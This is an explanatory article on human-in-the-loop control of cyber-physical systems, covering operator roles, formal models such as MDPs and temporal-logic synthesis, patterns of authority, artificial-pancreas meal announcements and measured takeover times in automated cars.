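# Human-in-the-loop control of cyber-physical systems: placing the operator, synthesising the control protocol and handling errors

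## Background: control loops, operators and formal models

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls, such as a car, a chemical plant, a power grid or an insulin pump. In many of these systems a person shares the control. A driver takes the wheel when the car requests it, a plant operator approves opening a valve, and a patient with diabetes enters a meal into the pump. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop control and call the physical process the plant. Here, "operator" means the person, whether driver, pilot or patient. Designing such a system means writing a control protocol, a rule that specifies what the machine does and who has authority in every situation.

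The difficulty is mostly in modelling the operator. Engineers can derive a model of a boiler from physics and test software until they trust it, but they do not design the operator. Control theory and computer science offer ways to prove that a protocol keeps a plant safe, but each proof holds only for a model of the system. When a human shares control, that model has to include the operator.

### The feedback loop

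The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for staff of nuclear facilities, introduces feedback with a water tank. A transmitter (the sensor) measures the water level, y, and a controller compares it with the desired level, or setpoint, r. From the error, e = r − y, the controller computes how far to open the supply valve (the actuator), which changes the flow into the tank. The new flow changes the level, the transmitter measures it again, and the cycle repeats. A pump that doses chemicals at a fixed rate has no feedback, so if the water chemistry drifts, the rate stays the same until someone adjusts it.

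The textbook chapter *Boiler Water Level Control System Example* explains why the water level in a steam boiler's drum must be controlled. If the level is too low, the tubes run dry and the fire burns through them, and if it is too high, liquid water leaves with the steam and causes trouble downstream.

A person can enter this loop at several points. The operator is least involved when choosing only the setpoint, the level that the controller then maintains. A designer can limit the harm from a badly chosen setpoint. In the boiler chapter, the transmitter covers only the band from 40 to 60 per cent of the drum, so an operator who enters an extreme value still cannot run the drum empty. In manual mode, the operator is more involved and moves the valve directly. The display still shows the level, but the controller no longer acts on it, so the operator alone must hold the level. If the automatic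 control fails, the Department of Energy expects the operator to take over and run the process by hand.

Switching between the modes is a hand-over, a transfer of control between machine and operator, and the handbook gives a short protocol for it. Suppose the controller holds the valve at 70 per cent open while the manual knob is set to 30. Flipping the switch would make the valve jump, which can swing the level widely or damage the valve. So the operator first turns the switch to a balance position, adjusts the knob until the two outputs agree, and then changes over. On newer "self-balancing" stations, the idle output follows the active one automatically. The procedure matches the two outputs but does not address the harder problem of whether the operator knows what the plant is doing at the moment of the switch.

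In the tank example, the handbook counts the operator who presets the level as "not part of the system". That boundary is sensible when the operator adjusts the dial once a shift, but not when the operator's actions feed back into the plant minute by minute, because a proof that leaves the operator out then doesn't apply to the system that is running.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation distinguish a human *in* the loop from a human *on* the loop, but they use the terms inconsistently. Baum and Laux (2026) draw the distinction most sharply in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce its output without the person, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. By this test, someone whose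 sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even if they sign mechanically, and someone who attentively watches a screen and has a veto is still on the loop.

A driver's place in the control loop can differ between processes in the same car. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and makes emergency stops too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and count it as a form of being on the loop.

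Industrial writers often mean a weaker arrangement. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a supervisory loop for factories in which software interprets the data and recommends an action, and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute it. The operator is in the loop by the causal test, since no action is taken until the operator executes it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that vendors and regulators call systems "human in the loop" to reassure people, without showing that the person has any effect. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses occurred in decision tasks. Those studies concern decisions rather than physical control, so the result applies only loosely to cyber-physical systems. Wilson and colleagues exempt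 physical control from their complaint about the loop metaphor, because information in a robot or plant does flow in from sensors and instructions do flow back to actuators, but their demand for evidence of the person's effect still applies there.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The idea of including a person in a control loop goes back at least to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and his concept of supervisory control. A computer closes the fast loop through its own sensors and actuators. The operator programs it from time to time, receives information from it continually, and steps in to change the program. Setting the tank's level and watching the gauge is a simple example. Supervisory control suits remote machinery especially well because the computer makes rapid corrections on site, so a slow link delays only the operator's instructions. It also lets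 engineers automate the part of a task they understand and leave the rest to the operator, which is convenient for the engineers but burdens the operator.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) equates supervisory control with being on the loop, while Wilson and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's own drawing as a real case of a human in the loop. The causal test gives a definite answer. The operator is on the loop while the computer runs by itself, and in the loop when the computer has finished an order and is idle until the next one.

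Sheridan and his co-workers also ranked arrangements by how much the machine does on its own. At level 5 of their scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it allows the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The levels are only one step apart, but Baum and Laux point out that the human's control changes from a gate, which holds the action until the human approves, to a switch, which stops it only if the human intervenes. The difference for safety is large, because an operator who has fallen asleep blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether acting or waiting is more dangerous for the plant.

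SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out a six-level scale specific to driving. The levels depend on who performs the moment-to-moment driving and who performs the fallback when something fails or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
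|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | driver | driver | driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | system does one, driver the other | driver | driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | system | driver, with limited help from the system | driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | system | system | a user who stands ready |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | system | system | system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | system | system | system |

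Levels 1 to 4 apply only within a stated domain, such as motorways in dry weather, and Level 5 has no such limits. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, puts Waymo's cars at Level 4.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for shared control. At Level 3 the user need not supervise, but has to respond when the car issues a request to intervene. At Level 4 the car reaches a fallback state by itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside, even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep. A Level 3 user is therefore not needed for most of a journey, but must be ready to take over at short notice. SAE International describes the request as coming in "sufficient time" for a proper response, and engineers can learn how long this takeover time is only by measuring people.

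SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the roles that a system's design assigns. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. An engineer can therefore use a level to identify what the designers expect of the operator, but needs empirical evidence to judge whether a person will do it.

### Formal ideas in one small tank

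To prove anything about a shared system, engineers need a model that includes the operator. A toy version of the tank shows the main ideas. Its level can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, where 0 means dry and 4 means overflowing, and it starts at 2. Once a minute, the machine sets the supply valve, which adds one unit when open. At the same moment, the operator sets an outlet valve, which removes two units when open, or whatever is left if there are fewer than two.

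The level is the *state* of this model and the valve settings are the *actions*. A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. The machine's obvious strategy is to open the supply at levels 1 and 2 and shut it at 3.

Suppose the engineers have watched the operator for some weeks and found that the outlet is open in one minute out of ten, at random. They can then model the operator as a probability. At level 2 with the supply open, the next level is 3 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. A model with states, actions to choose from and known probabilities for the outcomes of each action is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Under the machine's strategy, the tank runs dry exactly when the operator opens the outlet two minutes in a row. If p is the chance of an opening in any one minute, the average time until this happens is (1 + p)/p²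 minutes, and no other strategy gives a longer average. With the same plant and controller, the average is 110 minutes for p = 0.1 and 10,100 minutes, or about a week, for p = 0.01.

Now suppose there is no reliable value for p. The operator becomes a second player who may do anything, and the model becomes a *two-player game* (or a stochastic game if chance also plays a part, for example because the supply valve sometimes sticks). To find out what the machine can guarantee against every possible operator, including a confused or hostile one, the engineers work backwards from the bad states. At level 1, an open outlet empties the tank whatever the machine does. At level 2 an open outlet leaves at most 1, and at level 3 it leaves at most 2. An operator who holds the outlet open therefore drains the tank within three minutes from any level, so the machine cannot guarantee that the tank won't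 empty.

Engineers often write what they want from the system, the *specification*, in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic:

- *Always* A: A holds now and at every later step. "Always, the level is between 1 and 3" is the basic safety requirement here.
- *Eventually* A: A holds now or at some later step, as in "eventually, the level is 3".
- *Next* A: A holds one step from now.
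- A *until* B: A holds at every step before B does, and B does come about. "The supply is open until the level is 3" fails if the level never gets to 3, however long the supply stays open.

A specification is *realizable* if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does, and here the environment includes the operator. It is not enough that some histories satisfy the specification. Many histories keep the tank level between 1 and 3 forever, including all those in which the operator leaves the outlet alone, but the requirement is unrealizable because the machine cannot guarantee that one of them occurs.

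Engineers usually resolve this by writing down an assumption, such as "always, if the outlet is open, then next it is shut". The weaker specification "if the operator keeps to this, then always the level is between 1 and 3" is realizable, and the machine's obvious strategy realizes it. An opening takes the level down to 1 at worst, and the pause that follows brings it back to 2. *Synthesis* automates this work. An algorithm takes the model and the specification and either computes such a strategy or establishes that none exists. The result is correct for the model, but the proof doesn't show that a hurried person will wait a minute between openings. An interlock on the outlet could enforce the pause, but it would overrule the operator.

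The two models can also give different results for the same requirement. In the game, "Eventually, the level is 3" remains unrealizable even under the assumption, because an operator could open the outlet every other minute and keep the level alternating between 2 and 1 forever, although such an operator will probably never exist. In the MDP with p = 0.1, the level reaches 3 before the tank runs dry with a probability of about 0.99, but this result depends on the value of p, which may be wrong.

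### Three challenges from 2013

In *Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues (2013) named three challenges in turning this kind of theory into working systems: understanding the full range of human-in-the-loop controls, extending system identification or other techniques to model human behaviour, and incorporating those models into the formal methodology of feedback control. They considered the last the most important.

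The spectrum matters because an analysis made for one operator role may be useless for another. In the tank example, an operator who presets the level, one who works the supply valve by hand and one who opens the outlet are three different components.

System identification means fitting a mathematical model to recorded inputs and outputs. It works well on motors and furnaces, and researchers have since applied it to people. In *The Impact of Command-Following Task on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, Seyyed Mousavi, Matveeva and colleagues had 44 people interact with the same dynamic system 40 times each over a week, in four groups with different sequences of command-following tasks. From each trial they estimated the person's control strategy, both the part that reacts to the measured output (feedback) and the part that acts directly on the command (feedforward). This describes the operator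 in much more detail than a single number p. However, the participants were tracking commands throughout each trial, and the commands were no faster than half a cycle per second. There is very little data to fit when an operator watches a quiet display for three hours and then has to act.

The third challenge is harder than the toy example suggests, because the example fixed p by hand before the machine's strategy was computed. A real operator's behaviour depends on the display, on fatigue and on what the machine has just done, so a new control strategy can change the behaviour it was designed around. A guarantee that holds despite such changes needs a model of how the operator responds to the machine as well as to the plant. Industry still has work to do even on simpler arrangements. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, published thirteen years after the three challenges, describes the practical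 implementation of human-in-the-loop systems across the factory as still open.

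## Choosing the operator's place in the loop

Before engineers can model the operator, someone has to decide what the operator will do. In *Review of Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical Systems (HiLCPS)*, Tehrani, Wang and Wang (2019) found that the literature did not clearly identify the roles people should take. This is partly because "role" covers two separate decisions: where the person connects to the loop, and who has authority when person and machine disagree or when the person does nothing.

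### Samad's four templates

In *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, Samad (2023) surveys applications in aerospace, buildings, robotics, healthcare, cars, power systems and the process industries, and sorts them into four architectural templates by where the human appears in the block diagram.

When the **human is in the plant**, the person, or part of their body, is part of the process being controlled. For example, a cardiac pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and sends a pulse when the next one is late. The patient gives no commands, so the designer is uncertain about the patient's physiology but has very little uncertainty about their decisions.

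A **human in the controller** does some of the work of turning measurements into actions. One large ethylene complex, for example, has about 5,000 control loops and about 15 control-room operators, or more than 300 loops per operator. The automatic controllers make the fast corrections, while the operators choose setpoints and take over individual loops by hand.

In **human–machine control symbiosis**, the person and machine act together continuously as one controller. For example, when a surgeon moves the hand controls at the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, the robot scales the movement down, filters out tremor and moves the instruments.

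**Humans in multi-agent loops.** Several people and several machines run their own control loops, which disturb one another. Samad (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control*, called this template "humans-in-control-loops", though that name would fit all four templates. Samad gives cities with both self-driven and human-driven cars as a vision of the future, and Waymo's cars already drive in such traffic. The designer writes a protocol for one car and cannot choose how the other drivers behave.

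A person can occupy two of these places at once. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018), which uses a similar four-way list, gives the example of a community managing a shared resource, where the controller regulates people's consumption and the same people decide what the controller should do. A diabetes patient with an insulin pump also occupies two places, since the patient's body is the plant and the patient enters meal data.

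The double role causes a technical problem because many methods for computing provably safe controllers treat human inputs as external disturbances, like gusts of wind. According to *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems* (2024), that assumption often fails in real use because people respond to what the system is doing. A patient who sees a high glucose reading may give extra insulin by hand while the pump is already correcting the same reading, and the two doses add up. The paper therefore models the human and the controller as a single system.

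### A taxonomy based on the machine's processes

The textbook chapter *Theory of HiTLCPSs*, from a 2018 book by Nunes, Sá Silva and Boavida, divides human-in-the-loop systems by process instead of by the operator's position. In *data acquisition*, sensors gather data about the person. In *state inference*, software estimates the person's physical or psychological state and sometimes predicts how it will develop. In *actuation*, the system may act on the result. A drowsiness monitor in a car does all three when it films the driver's eyelids, estimates how sleepy the driver is and sounds a warning.

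A designer who wants the car to respond to drowsiness needs both schemes. Samad's templates place the driver in the controller but don't show that the car must also estimate whether the driver is awake. The three processes include that estimate but don't specify who decides when to brake.

The book also separates "closed-loop" systems, which act directly on the person or the environment, from "open-loop" ones, which only inform. These terms can mislead in a safety analysis. A glucose sensor that only displays its reading is open-loop by this definition, but a patient who doses from the display closes the loop, and a wrong reading then produces a wrong dose.

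*Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications* (2018) has the closest published scheme for authority, a scale for factories. At the "manual" level, the system supplies data and the human makes every decision. At the "tool" level, the human guides the system and makes most decisions. At the "automation" level, the system guides the human and makes most decisions, but leaves adaptation to the human. At the "full" level, the human only supervises. "Most decisions" is too vague for a control protocol, because an accident can depend on who made one particular decision.

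The familiar labels don't settle the matter either, because their definitions vary. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for uninterrupted physical control, such as driving a car. This excludes an operator who approves each action, although that operator is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test.

### Six patterns of authority

Instead of using the labels, a designer can specify who acts by default, how much time the person has, what information they need, and what happens if they do nothing. The table gives these details for the six arrangements designers usually choose from.

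| Pattern | Who acts by default | Time the person has | Information the person needs | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each action | nobody; the machine proposes and waits | as long as the plant can safely stay as it is | the proposed action, the plant's state, the cost of waiting | the action does not happen |
| Operator watches and can veto | machine | from the announcement until the action starts or becomes irreversible | advance notice, and a separate reading to check it against | the action goes ahead |
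| Machine requests help | machine, up to its limits | from the request until the machine must begin its fallback | what the machine cannot handle, and the plant's current state | the machine goes to its fallback state, if it has one |
| Commands are blended | both at once | none to spare; the person acts continuously | the machine's current command and how much weight it has | the machine's share of the command acts alone |
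| Filter corrects the operator | operator | the operator's normal reaction time; the filter does not wait | where the limits are, and when the filter is acting | the filter acts only if the plant heads for an unsafe state |
| One operator serves many machines | each machine | the time one machine can wait, minus the time in the queue | which machine is most urgent, and what it has been doing | each machine carries on or goes to its fallback state |

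The MAPE-K loop, which Kephart and Chess described in 2003, helps to place the operator. It is a standard diagram for self-adaptive systems, whose software changes its own behaviour as conditions change. The software *monitors* the plant, *analyses* the data, *plans* a change and *executes* it, drawing on shared *knowledge*. An operator who approves actions sits between planning and execution. One who answers a request for help contributes to the analysis or the plan. With a filter, the operator makes the plan and the software analyses it before execution.

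The weak point of such diagrams is timing. Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, identifies the different "operational cadences" of humans and machines as one reason engineers still struggle to fit people into MAPE-K loops. The software may complete many cycles while a person reads one message, so the protocol has to specify what the software does in the meantime. Pfister's paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis and does not offer a tested solution.

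#### Approval and veto

The toy tank from the previous section shows why it matters what happens when a person does nothing. The machine could keep the level between 1 and 3 as long as the operator never opened the outlet two minutes running. Suppose a colleague must approve every opening of the supply valve. The level is 2, both valves open, and the level falls to 1. In the next minute the outlet stays shut and the supply should bring the level back to 2, but the colleague is on the telephone and approves nothing. The level stays at 1, the outlet opens again, and the tank runs dry, so a single missed approval breaks the guarantee. If the colleague had held a veto instead, the supply valve would have opened during the call and the level would have returned to 2.

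A faulty sensor reverses the result. If the transmitter reads 2 when the true level is 3, the machine opens the supply, and with the outlet shut the tank overflows. A distracted colleague with a veto lets this happen, but if the machine needs the colleague's approval, the supply stays shut. An attentive colleague who looks at the tank prevents the overflow deliberately. The designer therefore has to consider how likely each failure is as well as how much harm it does.

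Requiring approval also keeps the operator informed. Wilson and colleagues mention a 1991 account of "management by consent" in aviation, which requires the pilot's involvement and hence some awareness. A veto doesn't ensure this awareness, and it is of little use without enough notice. If the machine announces an action two seconds ahead and the operator needs five to notice, understand and respond, the operator can't veto it in time.

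#### Requests for help

A machine can request information or request that someone take control, and these requests carry very different safety risks. A driverless car at roadworks might query a remote assistant about which lane is open, but it stays in control and waits if the answer is late. At SAE Level 3, the car requests that the user take over driving, and a late response is dangerous unless the car can stop safely by itself.

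An early warning can give the operator more time. Pfister cites a framework by Li and colleagues in which the system sends the operator a *preparatory notification*, so that they can turn their attention to a task before it arrives. This helps with events the machine can predict, such as the end of the motorway, but not with sudden ones, such as a tyre falling off the lorry ahead.

#### Blending and filtering

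Lane-keeping assistance is a common form of blending. The car applies a turning force to the steering wheel, the driver feels it and can yield or resist, and the front wheels follow the sum of the two forces. Either the operator or an algorithm can set the weights. If an algorithm sets them, authority can shift in the middle of a bend without the driver deciding it, so the driver needs to feel the shift through the wheel. Inaction also needs care, because if the driver lets go, only the machine's share of the steering remains, and its designers may have made it strong enough only to assist a driver, not to take the bend alone.

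With a filter, the operator keeps control until a command would lead to danger. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, the pilot flies, and the flight computers cap the bank angle at 67 degrees in normal operation. The boiler transmitter that covers only the middle of the drum is a similar but much cruder safeguard, which stops an extreme setpoint from emptying the drum. The operator needs to know where the limits are, because an unexplained correction looks like a fault, and an operator who suspects a fault may fight the correction or switch the system off.

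#### One operator, many machines

When one person serves many machines, the time available depends on what the other machines are doing. Suppose each machine requests help once an hour on average, at random, and each request takes two minutes on average. With 20 machines the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. By the standard formula for a single-server queue, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

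wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. For 20 machines, ρ is 2/3 and the wait is 4 minutes. For 25 machines, ρ is 5/6 and the wait is 10 minutes. At 30 machines the operator can no longer keep up at all. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, and in practice they often don't: a storm or a network failure can make every machine request help at once. The fallback state therefore has to be one in which a machine can stay for a long time.

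### Worked example: should the patient announce meals?

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Without automation, the patient is the controller, checking glucose up to nine or ten times a day, estimating the carbohydrate in each meal and choosing a dose. An artificial pancreas automates some of this work with a glucose sensor under the skin, a control algorithm and a pump. The designer must choose whether the patient announces each meal, usually with a carbohydrate estimate, or a fully automatic loop infers meals from the sensor readings.

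IEEE CSS's *Dynamics and Control for the Artificial Pancreas* (2019) compares insulin, which lowers blood glucose, to a brake pedal, and the hormone glucagon, which raises it, to an accelerator. Most pumps deliver only insulin, so the controller has no accelerator and cannot take back insulin already delivered.

#### What an announcement gains

Suppose that glucose stands at 120 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and rises by 2 mg/dL a minute once food reaches the blood, and that insulin takes 15 minutes to start working. If the patient announces the meal 15 minutes before the rise, the insulin starts working as the rise begins. If the software instead needs 30 minutes of rising readings to detect a meal reliably, the insulin starts working 45 minutes into the rise, when glucose has already reached 210 mg/dL, above the usual upper target of 180. The numbers are illustrative, but the delay is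 inherent in feedback, which can correct an error only after it appears. An announcement is feedforward, which lets the controller act before the error appears.

If the algorithm responded to a smaller rise in glucose, it would sometimes give insulin when no meal had been eaten, because sensor noise can resemble the start of a meal. Without glucagon, it could then only withhold further insulin and wait.

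*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes this division of labour by modelling person and machine as coupled control loops, in which the machine contributes data and the person contributes information that the machine lacks. In its emergency care example, an algorithm uses health records to predict the resources a patient will need, while the staff know that this patient doesn't speak the language and will need more. Similarly, the diabetes patient knows about lunch before the sensor can detect its effect. The model is intended as a design aid and still needs validation, so designers can use it to help decide what to request from the patient, but not to predict how well the patient will supply it.

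#### What an announcement can cost

Patients forget to announce meals, miscount carbohydrate and give the dose at the wrong time. After a forgotten announcement, the sensor still detects the rise in glucose, and the automatic part of the system responds late. Overestimating carbohydrate is more dangerous than forgetting to announce a meal. For example, one unit of insulin might cover 10 grams of carbohydrate or lower a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. If that patient announces 80 grams but eats 60, the pump delivers two units too many, enough to lower glucose from 120 to 20 mg/dL, which is life-threatening. The controller can compensate by withholding background insulin, but at one unit an hour this takes two hours, and the surplus may act sooner.

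A rough inequality captures the choice. Let c be the share of meals that the patient announces correctly and w the share with a dangerous overestimate, and let the patient forget the rest. Let G be the benefit of a correct announcement compared with full automation, and L the harm of an overestimate on the same scale. Announcements are better on average if

c × G > w × L.

If the patient forgets a fifth of all meals and an overestimate does 20 times as much harm as a correct announcement does good, w has to stay below about 4 per cent. A pump that also delivers glucagon can counteract excess insulin, which makes L smaller. If L falls to 5 times G, w can be as high as 13 per cent.

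The inequality omits forgotten meals on the assumption that they turn out as they would under full automation. That holds only if the same algorithm runs in both cases. A designer who relies on announcements may tune the controller to respond cautiously to unexplained rises in glucose, and each forgotten meal then turns out worse than it would under full automation. Running the system with the announcements deleted would test for this.

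#### The choice

For a patient who uses an insulin-only pump and announces most meals with reasonable accuracy, meal announcements are worth keeping, provided that the system remains safe without them. Full automation is better for a patient who cannot announce meals reliably, such as a small child without constant supervision. With either design, the loop has to be automatic at night, because a sleeping patient cannot announce or correct anything.

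The iLet, a pump from Beta Bionics, is an intermediate design. Instead of counting carbohydrates, the patient enters which meal it is and whether it is about the usual size, larger or smaller. This gives up some accuracy, but the pump still receives the most valuable information, that food is coming, and the patient avoids a numerical estimate that people find hard.

Designers can also monitor the patient's part in the loop. AJMC's *Researchers Propose Model to Replicate Patient Experience in Artificial Pancreas System* describes a study that used a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between modes with different continuous equations, to detect "patient-in-the-loop" faults in real time. *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers for Human in the Loop* proves that a controller for insulin delivery or car braking meets its safety specification with probability at least p if the person's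 actions stay within a region computed from a model of that person. The guarantee doesn't hold for actions outside the region, so the designer has to find out how often they occur.

### Operators for appearance only

Some operators are put in the loop mainly so that somebody can claim the system has a human in it, a practice Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They point to legal incentives for it. Certain rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding even a passive person can stop those rights from applying. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues also quote Ben Green, who argued in a 2022 article on government algorithms that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed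 algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

The exemption that Wilson and colleagues make for physical control is narrower than it seems, because an operator who approves a machine's proposals in a chemical plant is doing a decision task, even though a valve moves afterwards. In the review of human-AI combinations that they cite, the combination lost performance where the AI was better than the human alone, and gained where it was not. This finding would need testing in control rooms before being applied there. If it holds there, an approval step that helps when a plant first opens could become harmful as the software improves, even if the operator's behaviour does not change.

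Wilson and colleagues also distinguish an information loop from a control loop. Someone who receives every alarm but whose commands arrive too late, or never reach the actuator, is only in the information loop. As a first check that the operator is in the control loop, a designer can trace the path from the operator's button to the valve and measure the total delay, including the time the operator needs to respond.

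The designer also needs evidence of the operator's effect on outcomes. Wilson and colleagues recommend recording how often people override the system and how often they go along with it. These counts aren't enough, because an operator who never overrides may have an excellent machine or may be approving everything unread. The designer also needs to know which overrides were right. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator blocks 6 of the wrong ones and 20 of the good ones. If a blocked action causes a minute's delay, the operator is well worth having. In the toy tank, where one missed opening of the supply can run it dry, the same record might be a reason not to have an operator there at all.

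Real errors may be too rare to measure this way, so the designer can insert false proposals during exercises or in a simulator and count how many the operator catches. The sample must be large, because catching 30 out of 30 shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 catches without a miss. Operators who expect a test are also likely to be more alert than usual. If the operator makes no measurable difference even in such tests, the designer should change the pattern of authority, or make the machine safe without an operator and stop counting the operator as a safeguard.

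## Checking that the operator has the time and attention

Each pattern of authority gives the operator a certain amount of time to act, and the designer has to find out whether that is enough. The best measurements come from driving, where researchers have spent more than a decade timing how long people need to take back control of an automated car. Evidence on attention and skill is patchier, and much of it comes from laboratories, cockpits and hospitals.

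### How long people take to resume driving

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on hand-overs from Level 3 cars to their drivers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Some other studies measure only until the driver's hands touch the wheel. That time varies little between situations, probably because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex, so it is a poor indicator of whether the driver has understood what is happening on the road.

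The largest collection of takeover times is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean times in it range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. These are group means, so they hide the slowest people in each group. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeover times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds with no emergency. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer.

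Some of the variation comes from traffic. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Some also comes from how the car makes the request. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds when the request was only visual and 2.15 seconds when the car also vibrated. The results for age conflict. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between young and old drivers, while Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers took longer.

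Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In Wu and colleagues (2024), the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before the car reached its limit, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Some of the slowest takeovers in relaxed experiments therefore come from people who saw no reason to hurry, and the driver who took 25.7 seconds might have been much quicker in an emergency. But drivers with very little time tend to overreact, and they handle the car worse.

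Takeover times from manufacturers' tests of real automated cars are short, but they are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over, because test drivers expect to intervene. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

The danger continues after the operator's first input. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads, all in Level 2 cars, which drivers are supposed to supervise by watching the road throughout. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each of these, they calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of them, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five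 seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

That doesn't prove the hand-over made matters worse, because drivers step in when a gap is already closing and brakes take effect gradually. But a protocol can't treat the car as safe from the moment the driver has control. These drivers also had an advantage over someone who looks up from a book and first has to work out what is wrong. Many of them had noticed the problem themselves, and in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

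### The distance a takeover uses

If a car relies on its driver to deal with an obstacle, it has to detect the obstacle early enough for the driver to take over and then stop. For a speed v, a takeover time T and constant braking a, the distance is

d = v × T + v² / (2a).

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 210 m during an assumed takeover time of 7 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, takes another 75 m. The total is 285 m, and the car covers nearly three quarters of it before the driver takes over. The car must therefore detect a hazard from 285 m away, which a bend, a hilltop or a lorry in front can make impossible.

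If the designers had planned on the average of 2.72 seconds instead, the distance would shrink to 157 m. A driver who needs 4 seconds would cover 120 m of that before braking and hit the obstacle at about 21 m/s, or 77 km/h. A driver who needs 7 seconds would hit it at full speed, before braking.

The number of drivers who are too slow for a given plan depends on the spread of times around the mean. In the 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for times with a long right tail, the share who are too slow is as follows.

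| Planned takeover time | Distance needed at 30 m/s | Drivers who need longer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s (median) | 195 m | 50% |
| 4.3 s (mean) | 205 m | 42% |
| 7.0 s | 285 m | 8% |
| 7.8 s | 309 m | 5% |
| 10.3 s | 383 m | 1% |

If the system allows only the mean response time, 42 per cent of these drivers will respond too late. Even 7 seconds is too short for one in twelve, so a driver who received one request a week would be late about four times a year. The last rows of the table depend heavily on the assumed distribution, because measuring a 1 per cent tail directly requires hundreds of drivers. The scenario was not urgent, and the same people might respond faster to an obvious hazard.

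Researchers often give drivers 7 seconds too, but they usually mean a *time budget*, which is the whole time until the car would reach its limit at its present speed. The driver has to take over and complete the manoeuvre within it. The 285 m above is a time budget of 9.5 seconds. If the driver has to brake to a stop from 30 m/s, a budget of 7 seconds leaves only 4.5 seconds for the takeover, and by the same log-normal estimate 38 per cent of the older readers would need longer. Liang and colleagues cite two teams that doubted the 7 seconds for other reasons. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers understood the situation poorly under that budget, and Eriksson and Stanton reported that it may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

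A very long budget also has drawbacks, because the driver may see nothing wrong when the request arrives and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car calculate the budget for each request by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. The budgets recommended in earlier experiments work out at a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6 seconds. In one of the few direct tests of the buffer, Li and colleagues (2021) tried 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions within their limit. The 285 m calculation includes a buffer of only 2.5 seconds, which is enough for the brakes but not for a driver who hesitates. A 4-second buffer would raise the distance to 330 m.

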